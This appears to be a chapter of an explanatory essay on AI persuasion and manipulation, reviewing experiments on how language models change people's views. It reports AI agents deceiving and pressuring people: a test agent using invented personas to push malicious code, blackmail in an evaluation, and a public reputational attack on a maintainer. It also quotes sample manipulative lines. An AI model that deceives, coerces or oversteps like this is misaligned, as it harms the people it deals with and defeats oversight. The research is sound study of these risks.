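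One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to complete the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer decides which changes to accept. The agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

A student had seen the proposed change and posted a warning about it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent argued with him from one account, then used a second to agree with the first. Believing that two people disagreed with him, the student began to doubt himself, but he checked the code again and confirmed that it was malicious. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he had thought he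 was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

Inventing the people was deception. Using one of them to back up the other was also manipulation, because it used a sensible habit against the student. People are usually right to reconsider when two others independently disagree with them, but here one agent was behind both accounts. None of this was coercion, because neither account threatened the student.

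AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, most in a single sustained effort. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive people, and that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task. Nobody had told it not to deceive them either. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

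### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The blackmail study may reveal little about real offices. Companies rarely leave an assistant with both evidence of an affair and a plan to replace it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer better alternatives. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated the scenario as fiction, it may only have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. Either way, the 96% figure is not an estimate of how likely an assistant is to blackmail its user.

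*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a response to the study, defends such tests. The best argument for them is that they are meant to show whether a model will do something at all, before anybody gets hurt. It would have been reassuring if the models had refused to blackmail even when they had no other way to avoid replacement, but most of them didn't refuse. Even a model that was only acting out a story is a concern, because an agent that mistakes a real office for a fictional one can still send real emails. AISI's agent seemed from its written reasoning to think at some points that it was in the real world and at others that it was still inside the test, but the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

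The July incident is only a partial answer to the objection, because it also began as a test. In a statement reported by Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare in *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*, Anthropic said the conditions were deliberately permissive and did not represent any of its production models. But nobody had written fake identities into the exercise or given the agent embarrassing facts to use.

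Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident outside any test. An autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, trying to coerce him into reversing his decision by damaging his reputation. Two incidents are too few to show how often agents behave like this. But nobody is known to have threatened either agent with replacement, as the engineer did in Anthropic's office. Each agent was trying to get code accepted by a person who could refuse it.

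## How persuasive are language models, and why?

AISI's agent argued with a maintainer and a student but persuaded neither. A system can have a reason to manipulate people and still be bad at it. Researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds, mostly about politics, but their figures don't separate honest arguments from dishonest ones.

### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. They ask eight people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They pick four at random to discuss the question with the chatbot, which argues in favour. The other four, the control group, chat with it about recycling. Then all eight rate their agreement again.

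| Conversation | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 30, 40, 50, 60 (average 45) | 44, 46, 58, 72 (average 55) |
| Recycling | 35, 45, 45, 55 (average 45) | 38, 46, 45, 59 (average 47) |

The people who heard the argument moved up by 10 points on average, but the control group also moved up by 2, perhaps because answering the question once had made them think about it. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 55 − 47 = 8 points.

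If people had chosen their own conversation, those who picked nuclear power might have been more willing to change their minds. Random assignment prevents this, but a group of four can still be unusual by chance, so real experiments use hundreds or thousands of people and adjust for their first answers.

Researchers usually call these points "percentage points", which can wrongly suggest that an effect of 8 means 8% of people changed sides. It could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80.

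### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Two versions of GPT were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. When the researchers contacted some of GPT-4o's users again a month later, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

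Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. The results suggest that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The small model's gain is more worrying because people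 can run such models on their own computers without a large developer's safeguards.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Each model received one of eight prompts. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out their views before arguing. The most effective prompt, which told it to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the simplest prompt's 8.3. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views first were both less effective than the simplest prompt.

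The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions they tested. But they randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so the information prompt may also have worked by making the model sound more authoritative.

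### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims. The model rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The combinations of model, training and prompt that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

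The evidence doesn't show that lies persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed to keep producing facts may run short of reliable ones.

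This isn't very reassuring, because the false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt it had lied.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports four experiments in which language models talked with voters. In three of them, held before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models argued for one of the two leading candidates. The fourth concerned a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds.

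In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among voters who opposed the model's candidate was about 10 points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Facts about policy were again more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's character. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though researchers had told them to be truthful. According to Nature Asia (2025), the effect in a real campaign is unclear because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That knowledge might have made them more resistant, but a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

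### Do models persuade better than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* found that studies comparing models with people had reached conflicting results, largely because they tested persuasion in different contexts. Such comparisons are also difficult because the human persuaders often have little reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and paid other people to persuade them to choose particular answers. Each persuader had to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. For some quiz takers, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person.

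People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Those steered towards the right answers scored 82% when the persuader was Claude and 78% when it was a person. Those steered towards wrong answers scored 55% with Claude and 62% with a person. Claude was better than the paid human persuaders at both helping and deceiving. DeepSeek V3, which the researchers tested later, did significantly better than people only at deceiving.

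On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer on those questions became less willing to follow Claude's later advice, while those who resisted a human persuader in the same way showed no such change. An assistant that talks to someone every night may therefore keep more influence if it rarely lies.

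In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several models against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and the best could win £1,000. Everyone communicated by text, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

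| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

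The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed, and the two were then equally persuasive. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell much more than their ratings of how well it understood them.

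This is better evidence for the importance of information than the earlier comparison of prompts, because the researchers directly limited how much the AI could write. It also shows how large an advantage a machine has in text, because a human debater can speak much faster than she can type, and a canvasser on a doorstep can use her face and voice.

In the last experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence.

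The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people who had discussed politics, most about ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. So one conversation changes most people's opinions only slightly in the long run.

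### Does it help to know the person?

Owen's assistant used information about him to tailor its sales talk, but researchers disagree about how much tailoring helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, these messages influenced people more than untailored ones.

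Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, however, found that political messages a model had tailored to people's demographic characteristics were no more persuasive than untailored ones. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three more elaborate methods of tailoring, using people's existing opinions and their reasons for them as well as facts such as age and party. These methods increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and none increased it by more than 1 point.

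Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts's result didn't prove tailoring useless. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed, and described the result as a likely lower bound because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

The findings may conflict partly because studies use "personalisation" to mean different things. A message can be tailored to how a person thinks, for example if she is anxious, or to her age and sex, which she may share with people who have little else in common with her. Neither kind of tailoring has to use anything she has told the chatbot.

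The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues measured how persuasive or effective people thought a message was, as well as outcomes such as how much they would pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also asked people to rate advertisements that suited their personality to different degrees. Hackenburg's experiments measured whether opinions changed, which ratings may not show because people can admire a message without changing their minds.

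The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what tailored messages are compared with. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale (2026)*, a study of donation appeals, tailored messages raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Messages tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worst. A study that compares well-matched messages with mismatched ones could therefore find an effect even if well-matched messages work no better than generic ones.

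Targeting a message to the listener may also add little when the message is a set of facts. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that targeting works only if different people respond differently to the same message. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI had a clear lead in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined. If the same facts persuade nearly everybody, a model needs little information about its listener.

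The small gain of 0.43 points also reflects only information the model had before the conversation began. Models in the "non-personalised" group could still adapt to each reply, for example if someone like Helen mentioned her father's brain tumour. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by using what a person tells it during the conversation.

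A newer experiment, *Sensed but Not Told (2026)*, tested a chatbot that secretly adjusted to signals from people's bodies during the conversation. In the 93 conversations analysed, people moved further towards the chatbot's position when it adjusted, but the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from almost no difference to about twice the average difference.

Tailoring can also put people off. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version used earlier conversations, another used answers from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. After the first day's conversation, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the third. The researchers suggest that a chatbot feels intrusive when it seems to know too much too soon. But the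 version with a memory had no earlier conversations to use on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

### Facts or pressure?

This evidence suggests that a chatbot is most likely to change people's political opinions by making a great many factual claims, true or false, which doesn't require finding their hidden fears. But few of these experiments tried using fear, loyalty or dependence, so it is still unclear how well those would work.

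In the 2025 study, facts persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to moral values did. None of the study's eight prompts told a model to use the much harsher tactics of frightening people, making them feel guilty or reminding them how much they needed it. Experiments that ask models to manipulate people and count the manipulative cues provide a more direct comparison between facts and manipulation.

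Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, including giving facts about the issue, appealing to empathy and outrage, and getting people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing.

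Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 when the model could combine all the strategies. The differences between most strategies were small, so this doesn't show that emotional pressure is much better than information. But a method's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two across 15 conditions was only 0.05. Owen's assistant, for example, could get him to buy a heart monitor without changing his opinion of them.

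The right kind of information can still prompt action. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve. Such an explanation appeals to what Witte would call response efficacy, the belief that a remedy works.

The conversations in these persuasion experiments were mostly between strangers, lasted about 15 minutes or less, and took place by text. Speech may work differently, but the limited evidence suggests that it can also persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face (2026)*, voice conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when nobody had told it to persuade them. When told to argue for one side, the model moved people by about 1 point on an 11-point scale, and when told to argue for the other, it moved them by about 0.4.

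The bigger gap in the evidence concerns longer contact. Over the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice, whichever version they used. Nobody tried to mislead them, so we don't know whether they would have followed bad advice just as readily. Five days is also much shorter than Owen's year, and a question about housing policy is less frightening for him than chest pain.

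These models may have persuaded people unfairly even when they used facts. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade. Susser and colleagues would count that as a reason to call the influence manipulative, even if every claim was true. Few people could check 37 claims during a short chat. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. If so, they aren't weighing the evidence, and a model could persuade them with a long list of bad reasons.

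## How is manipulation measured in people?

In a study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind told a chatbot, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to manipulate people and measured the effects. They ran nine experiments, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. The experiments had 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

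### Two chatbots and a set of cards

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they said how they felt about a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they said which of two food supplements they preferred, a weaker one or a stronger one with more drawbacks.

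The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to use particular manipulative cues to win them over to one side without revealing this goal. Others talked to a chatbot that also had a hidden goal, but was not told to use the cues and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest used no AI and instead turned over cards with short arguments or reviews, which also favoured one side. The study therefore measures how much more a one-sided chatbot influences people than one-sided written material does.

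Afterwards everyone gave their view again. People who had started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. People who had started neutral or on the same side counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs are convenient but crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides and a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

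The researchers also tested whether people would act. They asked participants to sign a petition or agree to see an adviser, then gave them a chance to spend part of their bonus for taking part. In the policy experiments, participants could donate some of it (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake a separate £1 on their investment plan, and in health, they could give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned at the end.

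### Eight cues and a judge

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues, which they chose with help from outside experts. The examples here are invented and show a chatbot arguing for facial recognition.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If a child goes missing, the people who opposed this will have to live with it." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without it, no station in the country is safe." |
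| Maligning a group | "The only people who object are criminals and their friends." |
| Doubt about one's surroundings | "The newspapers won't tell you this. They have their own reasons." |
| Doubt about one's own perception | "That isn't what you said a minute ago. Are you thinking clearly?" |
| False promise | "Once the cameras are up, your street will never have another burglary." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everybody sensible in your area already supports it." |
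| False urgency or scarcity | "You have five minutes to sign, and then the chance is gone." |

An LLM judge marked the cues in each of the chatbots' replies. On a set of clear examples that experts had labelled, it was right 94.8% of the time. It caught 93.8% of the real cues, and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. The human ratings weren't a reliable standard either, since whether a warning exaggerates a danger is often a matter of opinion. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople, but both levels of agreement were close to chance.

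The chatbot told to use manipulative cues did so in 30.3% of its replies, and the chatbot with only a hidden goal did so in 8.8%. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt. These figures come from the policy experiments alone, because the researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations. The rates are per reply, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. If every reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue, a conversation with five replies would include at least one cue 84% of the time with the first chatbot and 37% with the second. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, so this is a rough guide, but many people who talked to the second chatbot must have met some manipulation too.

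### Odds ratios

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Suppose 100 people read the cards and 30 of them change sides, while 100 others talk to a chatbot and 45 of them do. The odds of changing sides are the number who did divided by the number who didn't, which is 30/70 (0.43) for the cards and 45/55 (0.82) for the chatbot. Dividing 0.82 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of 1.9.

An odds ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards, and a ratio below 1 means it did worse. Here the odds ratio is 1.9, but the outcome was only one and a half times as likely with the chatbot (45 people against 30), not nearly twice as likely. The gap between these two ratios widens as an outcome gets more common, so it helps to see the percentages as well.

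### Strong in finance, weak in health

The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. Odds ratios relative to the cards are in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
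| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The chatbots had their largest effects in finance, but the biggest odds ratio, 4.76, is high in large part because only 17% of people who read the finance cards became surer of their choice. The chatbot told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 49% of its finance users, a smaller share than in policy or health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and the chatbot with only a hidden goal did worse than those cards.

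The chatbots had less effect on what people did with their money than on their opinions. Both got more people to stake their bonus in finance, but the small rise in donations could be chance, and hardly anything changed in health. As described, the finance measure would also count someone who ignored the chatbot's advice and confidently backed their own plan. The chatbots did raise the share of people who signed a petition, which costs nothing, from 34% to about 40%.

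### More manipulation, much the same result

In policy, the chatbot told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other one, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly. Across all three subjects, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a clear difference. The chatbot told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's beliefs on finance and health topics, and at changing their minds on health topics.

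This is the main evidence that propensity doesn't predict efficacy, and it is good evidence for policy conversations. It is weaker for health, where nobody counted the cues and the instruction to manipulate did affect beliefs. Even there, the cues may not explain the effect. People who discussed health with the chatbot that had only a hidden goal rated it 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 3.32 for the chatbot told to manipulate, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stilted on medical subjects, and the instruction to manipulate may simply have made it less so.

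The researchers randomised instructions, not cues, so the finding doesn't mean that manipulative cues have no effect. Some cues may have worked while others put people off.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign, in four of the six conditions. The researchers then ran existing methods for spotting manipulation on the transcripts and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. Labels for manipulative tactics had almost no correlation with the size of the shift. A general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the comparison counted movement in either direction, so it treated people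 who moved away from the chatbot's view the same as people it had persuaded.

A developer who counted only cues would therefore learn little about how many people a model can mislead.

### India and the other two countries

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while only five of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed a significant difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for something or part with money.

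The comparisons between countries show that people in India responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not that the chatbot manipulated them more easily into paying. The researchers pooled the conditions within each country, apparently including the people who only read cards. The tasks also differed. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and a national minimum wage instead of high-speed rail or public broadcasting, and their bonus was ₹180 instead of £3 or $3. Still, the comparisons show that a result from Britain can't be assumed to hold in India.

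### Why did fear go with less change?

Surprisingly, people were less likely to change their minds or become surer of their views when a conversation contained an appeal to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it contained remarks that maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. None of the individual cues was significantly linked to signing, donating or the other actions.

Owen's assistant used fear and guilt, among other methods, so this looks like good news for him. But making someone doubt their surroundings resembles what an assistant would do to turn Martin against his sister, although in a conversation about policy the doubt was probably about newspapers and officials, not relatives.

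The simplest explanation is that fear and guilt backfired. People may have felt pushed and resisted more, as some do when a frightening message offers them no good way to avoid the threat. Another possible explanation is that the model used fear when a person was already resisting, since the model, not the researchers, chose the cues during each conversation.

That could be misleading. For example, suppose 100 participants are stubborn and 100 are open-minded. Whatever the chatbot does, 10% of the stubborn participants and 50% of the open-minded ones change sides. The chatbot appeals to fear with 60 of the stubborn participants but only 20 of the open-minded ones.

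| | Heard an appeal to fear | Didn't hear one |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn people who changed sides | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Open-minded people who changed sides | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Everyone who changed sides | 16 of 80 (20%) | 44 of 120 (37%) |

Appeals to fear appear to cut the chatbot's success almost in half, although they had no effect. If they had raised each person's chance of changing sides by 5 percentage points, 25% of the people who heard them would have changed sides, and the appeals would still seem to make the chatbot less persuasive.

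There is some evidence that models behave like this. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used AI for analysis. When the consultants challenged the models' conclusions, the models tried harder to persuade them, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, instead of reconsidering.

Resistance alone can't explain the DeepMind study's results. If the model had used more of every cue when people resisted, maligning and doubt should also have been associated with less change. For resistance to explain the results, the model would have to use fear and guilt mainly on people who disagreed, and attack outsiders mainly when talking to people who were partly convinced. This is plausible, since it is easier to disparage a group to somebody who already dislikes it, but nobody has shown that it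 happened.

The choice of topic could also produce the pattern. A chatbot arguing against public money for broadcasters will naturally cast doubt on the media, whereas one arguing about facial recognition has more reason to mention terrorists. If people happened to be easier to persuade about broadcasting, casting doubt would look persuasive and appealing to fear would not. Differences between countries could have the same effect, since beliefs strengthened less often in India. Akbulut and colleagues report simple correlations, which don't adjust for topic or country.

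Finally, the judge may have detected only clumsy appeals to fear. The study defined an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates or invents a danger, so an effective but measured warning might not have counted. Models can be quite clumsy at manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of a manipulative chatbot. Its manipulation was often so blatant that they noticed it without help. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for their main experiment.

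### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether fear itself puts people off, researchers would have to control whether a reply appeals to fear, instead of leaving that to the model. People would discuss a policy with a chatbot as usual and rate their view again after its third reply. Software would then randomly pick one of three versions of the fourth reply, all containing the same facts. One would add a sentence exaggerating a danger, another would add a neutral sentence of the same length, and the third would add nothing. Everyone would then rate their view a final time.

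Random assignment would spread stubborn people about evenly across the three groups. If the frightening version moved people less than the neutral one, fear would be the cause of the weaker effect. If both versions moved people equally, the original correlation must have come from something else, such as which people had received the frightening messages. The rating after the third reply would also show whether fear backfires only on people who are already resisting. The same design would work for guilt, maligning and doubt.

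An experiment with fixed cues wouldn't be especially expensive. If the true effect were a drop from 45% to 40% in the share of people who change sides, about 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect it four times out of five. Researchers have already run such experiments, including with chatbots that used randomly picked replies to try to keep people from leaving. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about manipulative replies. Each participant saw 28 chatbot replies, 10 of which the researchers had scripted to contain a manipulative trick, and the researchers recorded whether people followed the advice that came with the trick.

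Akbulut and colleagues have the transcripts, so an easier check would be to see whether people's objections usually came before or after the appeals to fear.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

The DeepMind experiments mostly concerned choices with no right answer. A smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave people advisers whose goal was plainly bad for them, and found large shifts. It randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all built on GPT-4o. Each person worked through three situations involving either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

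Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a bargain that might not exist, a product well over the budget, and a cheap product with a subscription that cost more in the end. For emotional problems, they were to avoid the issue, to vent, or to blame oneself. A neutral adviser tried to help. A manipulative adviser was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third adviser had the same goal and also a list of psychological tactics. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

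| Adviser | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases from those in the table: 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table's figures are probably right, because they give an odds ratio of about 4, which matches the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report. The abstract's figures would give about 3.

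Neither number is directly comparable to DeepMind's, because the control groups differed. DeepMind's read cards that pushed people in one direction, while Sabour's talked to an adviser trying to help, which moved people to the best option in nearly a third of purchase decisions. The gap between 28% and 61% therefore reflects both the harm one adviser did and the good the helpful one did.

The list of tactics made no difference to how many people ended up with a harmful option, which again suggests that a hidden goal matters more than special techniques. But even the manipulative adviser without the list had each participant's personality test scores and instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities before replying, so it may well have produced the usual tactics anyway.

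The adviser given a list of tactics rarely used the harsher ones. In conversations about emotional problems, it tried to make the person feel good in nearly 46% of its replies and used guilt in about 5%. In conversations about purchases, it used false urgency in only 3%. Charm may be more dangerous than these harsher tactics. Between 76% and 87% of people described the manipulative advisers as helpful. In the purchase conversations, 29% of people whose manipulative adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose manipulative adviser had no list. In the emotional conversations, fewer than 10% did.

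The participants' choices were hypothetical. They imagined being someone else with a problem chosen for them, the products, such as a fitness tracker, had no brand names, and nobody spent any money, so participants lost nothing by accepting bad advice. The trial is good evidence that GPT-4o could make harmful options look attractive, but much weaker evidence about how many people would have paid for them.

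### What researchers may not do

No ethics committee would let researchers persuade a man with chest pain not to call a doctor. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so their participants risked a few pounds at most on things that didn't exist. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions. Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm and serious threats, and acknowledge that they may have underestimated manipulation where the stakes are higher. In all three studies, participants learned the truth at the end.

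These precautions remove much of what makes manipulation dangerous. The people most at risk are often not in the sample, and nobody in it is as frightened as Owen was that night. The experiments could therefore underestimate how easily people are manipulated, but low stakes could also lead them to overestimate it. Someone who wouldn't risk their savings on a chatbot's advice might risk a £1 bonus, or trust the chatbot because a university seems to be vouching for it.

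Google is looking for ethical ways to test more sensitive conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Simulated users avoid the ethical problem, and Akbulut and colleagues could give the model more aggressive instructions with them than with people. When they instructed the model to manipulate, the share of replies with a cue rose to 64.5%. But those conversations couldn't show whether anyone would have been persuaded.

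Dependence is the hardest of the three routes to study. Smith and colleagues warn that tests of manipulation must not do people long-term harm, so researchers shouldn't make somebody rely on a chatbot for company to see what they would then agree to. They could instead recruit people who already rely on one, with their consent, and have the chatbot recommend something that doesn't matter, such as one of two equally good podcasts. If it swayed them more than it swayed newer users, that would suggest that dependence gives it influence, but wouldn't prove it, because people who come to depend on a chatbot may have been easier to sway in the first place.

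## What can automated tests show?

Automated tests use only software, so researchers can run thousands of conversations overnight without hurting anyone. The tests measure a model's propensity to manipulate, or something close to it, rather than how well the manipulation works. They also differ a good deal in what they count.

### Choices in a game

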